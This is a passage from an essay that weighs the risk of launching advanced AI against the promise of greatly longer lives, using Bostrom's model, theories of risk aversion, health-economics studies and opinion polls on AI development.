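Bostrom includes this kind of caution in Appendix D. He uses the power formula with a γ of 0.26, and with low and high values of 0.15 and 0.35, based on health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. In the simple choice above, all values in this range give thresholds between 90% and 95%.

Bostrom's model differs from the table in three ways. First, he applies the formula to total QALYs, discounted at 3% a year, with life after the launch counted as twice as good. On that scale, a successful launch is worth about 65 and never launching about 18, so the prize is less than four times what the person already has, rather than 35 times. Second, he averages over the possible dates of death before applying the formula. Third, he uses the model to choose a launch date, with safety improving in the meantime, while the table compares launching now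 with never launching.

On Bostrom's scale, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching is 72% for a risk-neutral person and 61% for someone with a risk aversion (γ) of 0.26. In his formulas, the best launch date also changes modestly. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to about 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting about a year.

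As a check, Bostrom also tries a curve that levels off, from the same family as the last two rows of the table:

$$u(x)=\frac{1-e^{-\kappa x}}{\kappa},\qquad \kappa\approx 0.004$$

Bostrom chose this κ to match a γ of 0.26 at the value of a successful launch, which is 65 on his scale. This κ corresponds to a τ of 250, so even a successful launch leaves value well below its ceiling. The threshold for a now-or-never choice is then 69%, even higher than with the power formula. If τ were 20 on the same scale, the threshold would be 38%.

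Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the answer. That is true of the settings he tries, but they are all fairly mild, and none represents a person who thinks a normal lifespan contains most of what makes life worth having.

### The full cup

Separately from the model, Bostrom discusses people who hold what he calls the "full cup" view, that a human life is like a cup of limited capacity and there is little point in pouring in more after about seventy years. He distinguishes this from the idea of "fair innings" in bioethics, which is mostly about fairness between people. If 500 years became a normal lifespan, someone who died at 100 would have missed out on a fair innings but, on the full-cup view, would have lost little.

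Bostrom accepts that the full-cup view would make the best delays significantly longer. Success would be worth less, and young people, who haven't yet had their seventy years, would have more to lose from an early launch.

His main argument against it is that people confuse age with the problems that now come with it. Old people are often ill, lonely, in pain and losing their abilities, so more years of that understandably have limited appeal. A successful launch could restore their health and strength, keep their friends and family alive, and give them a far richer world to live in. He sees no reason why life would then stop being valuable after seventy years. He adds that old people often reject the view even under present conditions. Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health, and more than two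 thirds would give up a month at most.

Someone who holds the full-cup view can reply that the patients valued the coming year, but that wanting to be alive next year at the age of 85 is different from being willing to risk the next 40 years for a chance of living to 900. A life might also fill up for reasons other than ill health. A woman may feel that what she most wants, such as seeing her children grow up and finishing her work, fits into an ordinary lifespan. She may also care less about a person 900 years from now who will remember little of her present life. She can accept that later years have some value, because it is enough for the low thresholds in the table that the next 40 years contain most of it.

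Quality of life is a harder problem for her. Bostrom points out that a much better life would still be a large gain for someone who has little to gain from a longer one. Suppose a successful launch doubled the value of every year, including the next 40. The threshold would then rise from 13.5% to 57% if τ is 20, and from 2% to 51% if τ is 10. To resist a risky launch, she must therefore doubt that life would improve that much, or hold that the good a person can get from a better life is limited, as it is for a longer one.

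But Bostrom's argument is about what is good for people, and under the preference-based test the woman doesn't have to win it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this. If he is right and the reason is that the value of life levels off, τ would have to be below 9 years for a person with 40 years left. It seems likelier that many of these people would also have other reasons, such as distrust of the offer or a concern for future generations that Haggstrom says he shares.

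### One number for everyone

Suppose a planner uses the figure of 0.26 from health economics in the model. People's own choices now affect the answer, so has the planner switched to the preference-based test?

The planner has a good reason to borrow such a number. A theorist who only averages years must say that 50 more years for certain are worth no more than an even chance of 100 more years or death tomorrow, which *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* calls absurd. Counting later years for less avoids this conclusion, but it gives up part of the appeal of life expectancy, which is that anybody can measure it.

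The planner takes only γ from people's choices. A person whose γ is 0.26 could still reject the launch if she disagrees with the planner about the catastrophe probability or any other input.

One average also has to stand in for many different attitudes. Imagine that 90 people have a γ of 0.2 and another 10 have a γ of 0.8. The average is 0.26, so in the simple choice between 40 years and the launch, the planner concludes that everybody should accept a risk of up to 93%. The 90 would in fact accept up to 94%, but the 10 would accept only 51%. If the risk were 60%, the planner would call the launch an ex ante Pareto improvement, although 10 people out of 100 would refuse it with full knowledge of the odds. (Mixed attitudes like these also lie behind several impossibility theorems, and Buchak has a separate, more cautious rule for choosing on behalf of people whose attitudes are unknown.)

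It is also unclear what γ measures. Bostrom introduces it as the diminishing value of extra years, then says it can also be seen as a form of risk aversion. If γ describes how good extra years are, the planner has only improved the measure of welfare and still multiplies welfare by probability, so this is the welfare-based test with a number taken from elsewhere. If γ describes people's reluctance to gamble with their welfare, the planner has given up risk neutrality but imposes the same new attitude on everyone. The test is then a hybrid, because the planner no longer maximises expected welfare but still doesn't ask whether each person prefers the launch.

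Bostrom notes in a footnote that people's stated preferences may not match the launch date his model finds best for them, for reasons much like those Ana might have. Haggstrom thinks that putting people's real preferences into a model like Bostrom's would be very hard, and that getting around this by assuming people are confused about what they want would be paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes a version that would give people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

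### Is it rational to be cautious about welfare?

The planner could answer that people who refuse a gamble with higher expected welfare are making a mistake. Two separate disputes bear on this. One is whether rational people must maximise expected utility. The other is whether they must maximise expected welfare, a stronger claim known as Bernoulli's hypothesis.

Expected utility theory allows people to value extra years however they like, so Alice's preferences are consistent with it. It even allows a utility like Ana's, the square root of her welfare. But it rules out giving extra weight to the worst outcome because it is the worst, as Bob does.

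Buchak's case against this restriction relies partly on a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If nothing has a utility of zero, the two preferences require

$$0.10\,u(5\text{m})>0.11\,u(1\text{m})\quad\text{and}\quad 0.11\,u(1\text{m})>0.10\,u(5\text{m})$$

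No assignment of utilities fits both preferences under expected utility theory. But with the risk function r(p) = p², the two preferences are consistent if $5 million is, say, twice as good as $1 million, because the certain million gets extra weight for being certain.

A defender of expected utility can call these preferences irrational, or can describe the outcomes more fully. *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* gives the example of a 50-year-old who prefers 27 more years for certain to an even chance of 19 or 49, although the gamble offers 34 on average. Not knowing when he will die might make him anxious. If so, one possible outcome of the gamble is "19 years with anxiety", and once the anxiety is included, his choice may well maximise expected utility. This preserves the theory, but the theorist can no longer measure the man's welfare just by counting years.

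Buchak doubts that this strategy can explain every such choice. In her view, a person has to decide what they want, how likely each action is to bring it about, and how to trade a safe, modest result against a chance of a much better one. Expected utility theory allows only one way to make that trade, which is to go by average utility. Buchak thinks rationality allows more than one, just as it allows people to want different things.

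Her own theory has problems too. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree that expected utility theory forbids some reasonable preferences, but they think no existing theory, including Buchak's, handles risk adequately. One oddity is easy to work out. If r(p) = p², Bob is indifferent between 25 more years for certain and an even chance of 100 years or immediate death. Now let a second coin decide which of these two he gets. He faces a 25% chance of death, a 50% chance of 25 years and a 25% chance of 100, which is worth

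$$0.75^2\times 25+0.25^2\times 75=18.75\text{ years}$$

to him. So he would give up about six years to stop a coin from choosing between two options that he considers equally good. Other critics have raised the problem of Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss, and Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers them.

At the most cautious limit of Buchak's theory, a person looks only at the worst possible outcome. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) develops a version that gives the worst outcome infinite weight but still counts any improvement in a person's chances as an improvement. In the simple choice above, such a person would refuse a launch with any risk of death. Outside that example, looking only at the worst outcome doesn't help much, because a person could also die tomorrow on the slower path.

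Bernoulli's hypothesis is harder to defend than expected utility theory. Greaves defends it by arguing that "well-being" had no exact meaning before decision theory, and its supporters can also say that taking a risk itself affects a person's welfare. Cibinel objects to both defences with an example. Suppose you care only about how well a stranger is doing, and you know that he is either risk-averse and in some pain, or risk-seeking and in more pain. If welfare depended on risk attitudes, you should be indifferent between the two for some amounts of pain. Cibinel thinks you should always hope that the stranger is in less pain, because his attitude to gambling has nothing to do with how badly off he is. Cibinel admits that the example doesn't refute Bernoulli's hypothesis, but concludes that people can reasonably take a range of attitudes to risks to their own welfare, perhaps excluding the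 most extreme.

That last exception could matter for AI. If Bob values every year equally, he would need a risk function of about r(p) = p²⁴ to reject a launch with a 14% risk. That function treats an even chance of success like a chance of one in 17 million, and a planner could fairly call that much caution unreasonable. But Alice can reject the same launch without any special caution about gambles if she thinks her next 40 years contain most of what she wants from life.

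## Studies of how people trade risk against length of life

No formula can determine how much Alice would value a ninth century of life, so applying the preference-based test requires evidence about what people want. Nobody has faced a real choice between an ordinary life and the launch of risky AI. The closest evidence comes from a large body of work in which health economists ask people how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, for better health. Economists have also estimated how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs, and researchers have asked people directly in a few recent surveys how much AI risk is acceptable.

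### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks a person to imagine spending the rest of their life in poor health, say with constant back pain. A treatment would either cure the pain or kill the person at once. The interviewer starts with a chance of success that makes the choice easy, such as 99%, and changes it until the person finds having the treatment and living with the pain equally good. If that happens at 90%, the person would accept a 10% risk of death to be rid of the pain. Economists then give life with back pain a value of 0.9, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

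The same method works when the gamble offers more years of life instead of better health, as in the earlier choice between 10 years for certain and a chance of 20.

A time trade-off involves no risk. The person chooses between ten years with back pain and a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the two seem equally good. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* gives the general formula. If seven healthy years are as good as ten with back pain, then

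$$U(\text{back pain})=\frac{L(7)}{L(10)}$$

where L(T) is the value of living for T healthy years. Most researchers assume that every year counts the same, so that L(T) = T and the answer is 0.7. If later years count for less, the last three years are a smaller sacrifice, and back pain must be less bad than 0.7 suggests.

Both methods measure more than feelings about health. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* explains that answers to a standard gamble also depend on a person's attitude to risk, and answers to a time trade-off also depend on how much the person cares about later years. Alice and Bob might both turn down the same standard gamble, but if Bob does so because he dislikes gambling, only Alice would show caution in a time trade-off, which involves no gamble.

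### Do later years count for less?

Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, tested whether people value every year of life equally. They published the final version in 2006 as *Towards a better QALY model*.

The study first asked 977 people from the Spanish general population to value states of health using time trade-offs. Each person valued 13 of 43 states, which ranged from full health to severe problems with everything, including walking and anxiety. Each state was to last ten years, followed by death.

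Another 300 people then compared two lives, both ending with nine years of full health. In one, the person spent the whole first year in the state under study. In the other, the person split that year between full health and the worst state. Interviewers varied the split until the two lives seemed equally good. If every year counts the same, the values from the original survey should predict that split.

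The predictions were off by a statistically significant amount for 34 of the 41 states compared, in one case by more than three months out of twelve. Making the value of T years proportional to T^0.65, so that later years count for less, brought the predictions into line for 32 of the 41 states. A curve that levels off, like the one with τ in the previous section, did only slightly better than counting every year equally.

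An exponent of 0.65 corresponds to a γ of 0.35, the top of the range that Bostrom tries. His central value of 0.26 corresponds to an exponent of 0.74, the lowest average among the earlier studies that Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues review. The highest average is 1.03, and near the top of that range people count later years at full value or slightly more.

The Spanish result supports the shape of Bostrom's formula, but it can't show how people feel about risk because time trade-offs involve no risk, as Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues point out. Their exponent mixes the falling value of extra years with impatience, and they see no easy way to separate the two. Bostrom's model discounts future years by 3% and then applies γ to the total. If a γ from this kind of study already includes some impatience, the model counts that impatience twice and makes the planner a little too cautious.

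To measure Alice's kind of caution separately from Bob's, researchers must ask about risky choices and use a theory that allows for both. Bleichrodt and Pinto did this in work from 2001 that Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues cite. They used rank-dependent utility, a family of theories that share the structure of Buchak's and let people give bad outcomes extra weight. Even after allowing for this weighting, they rejected the assumption that all years count equally. But Doctor and colleagues, who used an even more permissive theory in 2003, found considerable support for that assumption. Some of the apparent decline in the value of later years may therefore reflect Bob's kind of caution.

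### How closely people hold on to life

The Spanish respondents were imagining illness and death, but both were close for the patients in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*. Tsevat and colleagues asked 414 patients in four American academic hospitals how much time they would give up for excellent health. On average, the patients considered a year in their current health equal to 9.7 months in excellent health. Fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, so comfort alone doesn't explain their reluctance to give up time.

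According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% of the patients would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, while 6% preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health. Depressed patients were somewhat more willing to give up time, but age, sex, race and education made no difference.

*Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) found more willingness to trade in a national sample of older Americans. On average, they treated 6.86 years of perfect health as equal to ten years of imperfect health. Their answers again varied widely, with a standard deviation of about three and a half years.

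Part of the reason is that people value survival itself to different degrees. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* gathers results from five research centres, all of which found that people who put more value on prolonging life gave up fewer years. Some who wanted to stay alive no matter what were reluctant to give up any.

It is hard to know whether such people would favour a launch. A patient who won't give up a month of life for better health might want a cure for ageing enough to risk her life for it, or might refuse to take any chances with the time she has left. Her answer is consistent with both, because in a time trade-off she considers shortening her life for certain, never risking it for a longer one.

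### From ten years to 1,400

The 10-year lives in the Spanish study are also a long way from the 1,400 years in Bostrom's models. Suppose one economist believes that the value of life follows the Spanish power curve, with an exponent of 0.65, while another believes that it levels off with a τ of ten years. They would interpret most time trade-offs almost identically:

| Healthy years judged as good as ten years in poor health | Value of poor health, power curve | Value of poor health, levelling-off curve |
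|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Yet for the earlier choice between 40 certain years and a launch that offers 1,400, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is 90% under the power curve and 2% under the levelling-off curve.

The curves differ for very short periods, where the Spanish data favour the power curve. But the second Spanish survey varied only the first year of a ten-year life, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The value of life could easily follow a power curve for several decades and then level off in the second century. Even 30 years may be too far to extrapolate. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues can't rule out that the biases in time trade-offs cancel out over such a period, so that counting every year equally works well.

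People can draw on experience when they answer questions about ten or 30 years, because most adults have lived through a decade and know people over 80. Nobody knows what it is like to be 600, so a person asked about it may have to invent a preference on the spot.

### The price of a small risk

Outside health economics, researchers can study choices with real consequences. Suppose a roofing job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a safer job that needs the same skills. If 10,000 people take the roofing job, they collect an extra $10 million between them, and on average one of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million:

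$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{1/10{,}000}=\$10\text{ million}$$

Economists compare thousands of jobs and use statistics to adjust for differences in skill, location and working conditions. The result is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, so it doesn't imply that workers would accept certain death for $10 million.

People who take dangerous jobs reveal real preferences about risk, which makes their choices attractive evidence for the preference-based test. But they probably mind danger less than most people do, and they may not know how dangerous their jobs are.

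Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the method to AI. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

$$0.01\times \$10\text{ million}=\$100{,}000$$

to each person, which is more than the country's yearly GDP per head of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 or 20 years away, people could pay by giving up 5% to 10% of their income each year until then. As a comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

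How much is worth spending on safety depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of safety work. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year when future generations were given no weight. In a third of the simulations the best level was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

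In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked whether to accept the risk. He now takes it for granted that somebody will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

### Why the price doesn't scale up

The same rate doesn't hold for larger risks. If a 1% risk is worth $100,000, a 50% risk would be worth $5 million at that rate. Most people don't have $5 million, so they couldn't pay that much to avoid the risk, and someone asked to accept it might refuse any sum.

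Jones runs into this problem at a risk of only 1%. A shortcut formula, which ignores the fact that each dollar matters more as people have fewer left, suggests spending about 40% of GDP a year on safety. His full model gives 15.8%. (The shortcut also ignores the diminishing returns to safety work.)

His formula for the welfare from consumption shows what happens at higher risks. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Over 40 remaining years, each year of life is therefore worth about 4.5 years of consumption. (The ratio was six in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which assumed lower consumption.) With γ at 2, as in Jones's model, and today's consumption set to 1, the welfare from a year of life is

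$$u(c)=5.5-\frac{1}{c}$$

This equals 4.5 at today's level of consumption and can never rise above 5.5. A person who faces an immediate risk of death x, and will consume c for the rest of her life if she survives, does exactly as well as today if

$$(1-x)\left(5.5-\frac{1}{c}\right)=4.5$$

The table compares the results with what the $10 million rate would give. All the amounts are permanent changes in yearly consumption.

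| Risk of death | At a flat rate of $10 million a life | Rise needed to accept the risk | Cut worth taking to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 45% | 100% | 31% |
| 15% | 68% | 386% | 40% |
| 50% | 225% | No rise is enough | 69% |

The flat rate works well for a 1% risk. At 10%, it gives less than half of the rise that the person would need, and above about 18% no amount of wealth could compensate her. Her refusal is rational and consistent with the same attitude to small risks, because extra money becomes less and less useful to her while the life she would be risking keeps its full value.

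A cure for ageing would offer a worker extra years as well as money, and the years may lose value more slowly than the money as she gets more of them. Wages for risky jobs such as roofing can't show whether they do. Dividing a $10 million value of life by 40 remaining years gives $250,000 per year, and a theorist could multiply that by 1,400 to value 1,400 years. But the result would depend entirely on the assumption that year 900 is worth as much as next year.

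### How much AI risk people say they would accept

In 2025, University of Queensland researchers surveyed 933 Australians about AI, and 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

The number in the title comes from comparing that standard with forecasts of AI risk. Noetel, a psychologist at the university, puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and the yearly death toll at about 150. Forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 2% and 12% by 2100, while AI researchers and company CEOs give figures between 2% and 25%. He writes that the least alarming comparison makes AI 4,000 times riskier than flying, like five large airliners crashing every day, which would kill about 600,000 people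 a year.

Noetel doesn't show how he gets from the forecasts to the 4,000, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. If 2% were the chance that everyone dies by 2100, the expected toll would be more than two million deaths a year, over 14,000 times that of aviation. Many people would also reject the comparison's assumption that a small chance of a vast disaster is equivalent to a steady stream of ordinary accidents.

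The 94% figure is weak evidence of what risk people would take for a longer life, because Noetel mentions no benefit offered to respondents in exchange for a lower safety standard. Passengers expect airlines to be extremely safe partly because airlines have shown that they can be. The same passengers might agree to a heart bypass that is thousands of times more dangerous than a flight.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey that did mention a benefit, though a national rather than a personal one. American national security professionals compared their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as at least ten million deaths, with the highest probability at which they would still pursue US leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the estimate was already at or above that limit. This design usefully separates people's estimates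 of the risk from their tolerance for it. But the survey received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI.

Another question in the Queensland survey comes much closer to Bostrom's gamble. Half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Turning down 20 more years of life to avoid a 1% risk of catastrophe is extremely cautious by the standards of the health studies. If a person has 40 years left and the catastrophe would kill her, the extra 20 years are worth a risk of up to 33% on a simple count of life-years. At the labour-market price of $250,000 a year, they are worth $5 million, or 50 times what Jones would have her pay to avoid a 1% risk. If she refused only because later years matter less to her, her γ would have to be about 0.98, far above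 the 0.35 in the Spanish study, or her τ would have to be below nine years. Refusing only out of Bob's kind of caution would require a risk function of about p⁴⁰.

Few people can be that cautious about their own lives, so most of those who refused probably had other reasons. Some may have been thinking of their children, or objecting to anyone imposing such a risk on the whole world. Others may not have believed in the benefits, or may have refused because of the word "catastrophic" without weighing the 1%. A single question can't separate these reasons, or show whether the same people would accept a 0.1% risk, or a 1% risk in exchange for another 500 years of life.

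The result only partly supports Haggstrom's guess that the average person would refuse a 1% risk even for a life of 1,000 years, because the survey offered 20 years and half of the respondents didn't refuse. If that half would really welcome the gamble, neither taking nor declining it is an ex ante Pareto improvement by the preference-based test.

Noetel reports that 80% of respondents in the Queensland study would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that even 50-year delays had majority support. In Bostrom's basic model, the ten-year delay would be a mistake because it would lower the average person's life expectancy from 1,330 years, with an immediate launch at 5% risk, to about 1,090. More than a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait. After a 50-year delay, life expectancy would be about 430 years, even if the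 risk had fallen to 0.5%.

On this question, a large majority prefers the option that the welfare-based test ranks lower. But the respondents may not have been choosing between the prospects in Bostrom's model, because Noetel doesn't mention telling them that a successful launch might cure ageing, or that they could miss the cure if the launch were delayed.

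## Opinion polls on the pace and safety of AI

Most pollsters ask simpler questions than the Queensland researchers, who specified the length of the delay and the risk it would remove. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

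### Too fast for most Americans

Other American pollsters have found similar results. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports the earliest figures below, which come from the 2023 AIMS survey. The middle row comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
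| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

An Economist/YouGov poll found a higher figure, 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The gap between 64% and 71% is larger than the AP-NORC poll's 2.9-point margin of error, so it probably comes partly from differences in question wording or in how the pollsters found respondents. Such differences probably also explain some of the apparent rise since 2023.

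In the two lower rows of the table, Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share saying "too fast", although 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and hardly any of AP-NORC's were. AP-NORC had more people who thought the pace was about right or too slow. This suggests, though only weakly because the polls were seven months apart, that people without a firm view don't make up much of the "too fast" majority.

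Answers also differed by party in the AP-NORC poll, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too quickly". President Trump has publicly opposed a slowdown, so some respondents may have been judging him as much as the technology.

A person can think AI is moving too fast and still dislike every practical way of slowing it. CBS News asked more directly what people wanted, and *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, though many were also optimistic about scientific advances.

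### Safety rules against speed

In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Large majorities of both parties chose the rules.

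The 80% support for rules in Gallup's survey is the clearest result for slower, safer AI in any of the American polls. But Gallup didn't say which rules it meant, so someone concerned only about the privacy of her medical records could have given the same answer as someone who fears extinction. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since the two shares add up to 159%, at least 59% of adults must have wanted both the rules and the lead. They can have both only if other countries also slow down or are far enough behind, and Gallup didn't mention what other countries would do when it asked about rules. Fox News (2026) found voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting alone.

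In August 2026, 59% of Americans said the government should regulate AI strictly because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The cautious side leads by 34 points, compared with 71 in the Gallup poll. The Rutgers question mentioned innovation as a benefit of minimal regulation, which may have won some people over, but strict regulation is also a bigger demand than keeping some rules.

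### Superintelligence and the end of ageing

In most of these questions, "AI" could mean chatbots, data centres or superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll separates these meanings. Bryson Gillette, the polling firm that ran it, reports the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Between 29 September and 5 October, 2,000 American adults read a short description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance on nearly all mental tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

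In a US poll, about 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That group was made up of 30% who said it should never be developed and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute has an interest in the result, since the poll came out alongside a public statement it had organised calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

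Still, this poll is more useful here than the others because respondents rated "ending disease, aging, and death", the source of nearly all the life-years in Bostrom's models. Of these respondents, 58% thought it was a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 22% thought it was a bad one. For "expert-level" AI, a less powerful kind that would match skilled human experts, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it. The two questions concern different systems, so the gap may not be entirely about ageing. But it fits the possibility that many people want medicine to cure them but not to keep them alive for centuries.

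Since 58% of adults called the benefit a good reason and 64% opposed development under current conditions, at least 22% must have done both. Like Ana, these people see what the launch could bring and still prefer the slower path, but they answered without the odds and lifespans she was given.

On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting for safety could cost them a great deal. Suppose people would call superintelligence safe once the catastrophe probability fell to 1%. If it starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is

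$$\frac{1}{0.105}\ln\frac{0.20}{0.01}\approx 28.5\text{ years}$$

About half of the people now alive would die of other causes during that time. Life expectancy would be about 700 years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch. A respondent who chose "only once it is safe" might accept those losses, or might have been thinking of a wait of two or three years.

An informal website, *Should we build ASI*, comes closer to stating the full gamble. It asks visitors to vote on whether to build a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of curing all diseases, letting people live as long as they want and making everyone extremely rich, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Its visitors are self-selected, so their votes would be weak evidence of public opinion, but a pollster could put a similar question to a representative sample.

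### How far wording moves the answers

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and research group, gave 1,007 likely voters several versions of the same choices about AI regulation. One option, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred those standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

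Voters who rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last would give exactly this pattern of answers, so they need not be confused. The 63% figure reflects a preference for the ban over the alternative offered, and support for the ban fell by 42 points when voters were given a milder alternative.

| What pollsters changed | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to a temporary ban: no regulation, then mandatory standards | Ban more powerful AI | 63% | 21% |
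| Alternative to a data-centre ban: no AI rules, then AI guardrails | Ban local data centres | 57% | 38% |
| More detail in a 2023 question on the pace of AI | Slow AI down | 72% | 72% |
| The same added detail | Speed AI up | 8% | 15% |

The last two rows come from an earlier poll by the AI Policy Institute, which *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* also describes. The extra detail raised support for speeding AI up by a modest seven points, which nearly doubled it, but the gain came from people who had chosen neither answer, and the large majority for slowing down did not change. None of the changes in wording mentioned that people might miss out on a cure for ageing because of a delay, so the results are little guide to how many would switch if they knew.

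The format of a question can affect the answers more than the details of the policy. In the June 2026 survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That policy is only somewhat weaker than the temporary ban, which just 21% preferred to mandatory standards. It would allow systems that are more powerful than today's but not smarter than humans. People who are asked only whether they agree with a statement don't have to give up an alternative, and some tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out.

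The Future of Life Institute's poll shows signs of the same habit. Among respondents who worked in AI, slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. Asking people about opposite statements can limit the problem. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". It reverses the score for the second statement before averaging, so a person who agrees with both ends up in the middle.

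The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and a majority supported it under every wording, from 59% to 78%.

### More hopeful countries

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and people in many other countries are more positive about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

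Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) reports on a 2025 survey of adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy. Only 16% of adults in South Korea and 19% in India were mainly concerned, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*.

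Hope and worry about AI often go together. In a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited about it, so at least some were both. Worry also extends beyond the United States. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Public First, a British firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

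These international results don't measure views on the pace of AI development. An Indian who looks forward to AI tutors and better hospitals might still want companies to take ten more years to build superintelligence. She might also feel hopeful because she expects her government to keep AI safe. Pew Research Center found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. If trust explains much of the optimism, people in hopeful countries may be no more willing than others to accept a risk of catastrophe.

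The American majority may not exist everywhere. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that, across nine Western countries, people in the English-speaking ones were consistently more negative about AI than people in Western Europe. The polls on slowing AI down come from the United States and, in the case of the Queensland survey, Australia, which are both in the more negative group. Asking the same question worldwide is also hard. Lau and Nugroho (2026) point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that many people in some countries have heard of AI but never used it, and that a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another.

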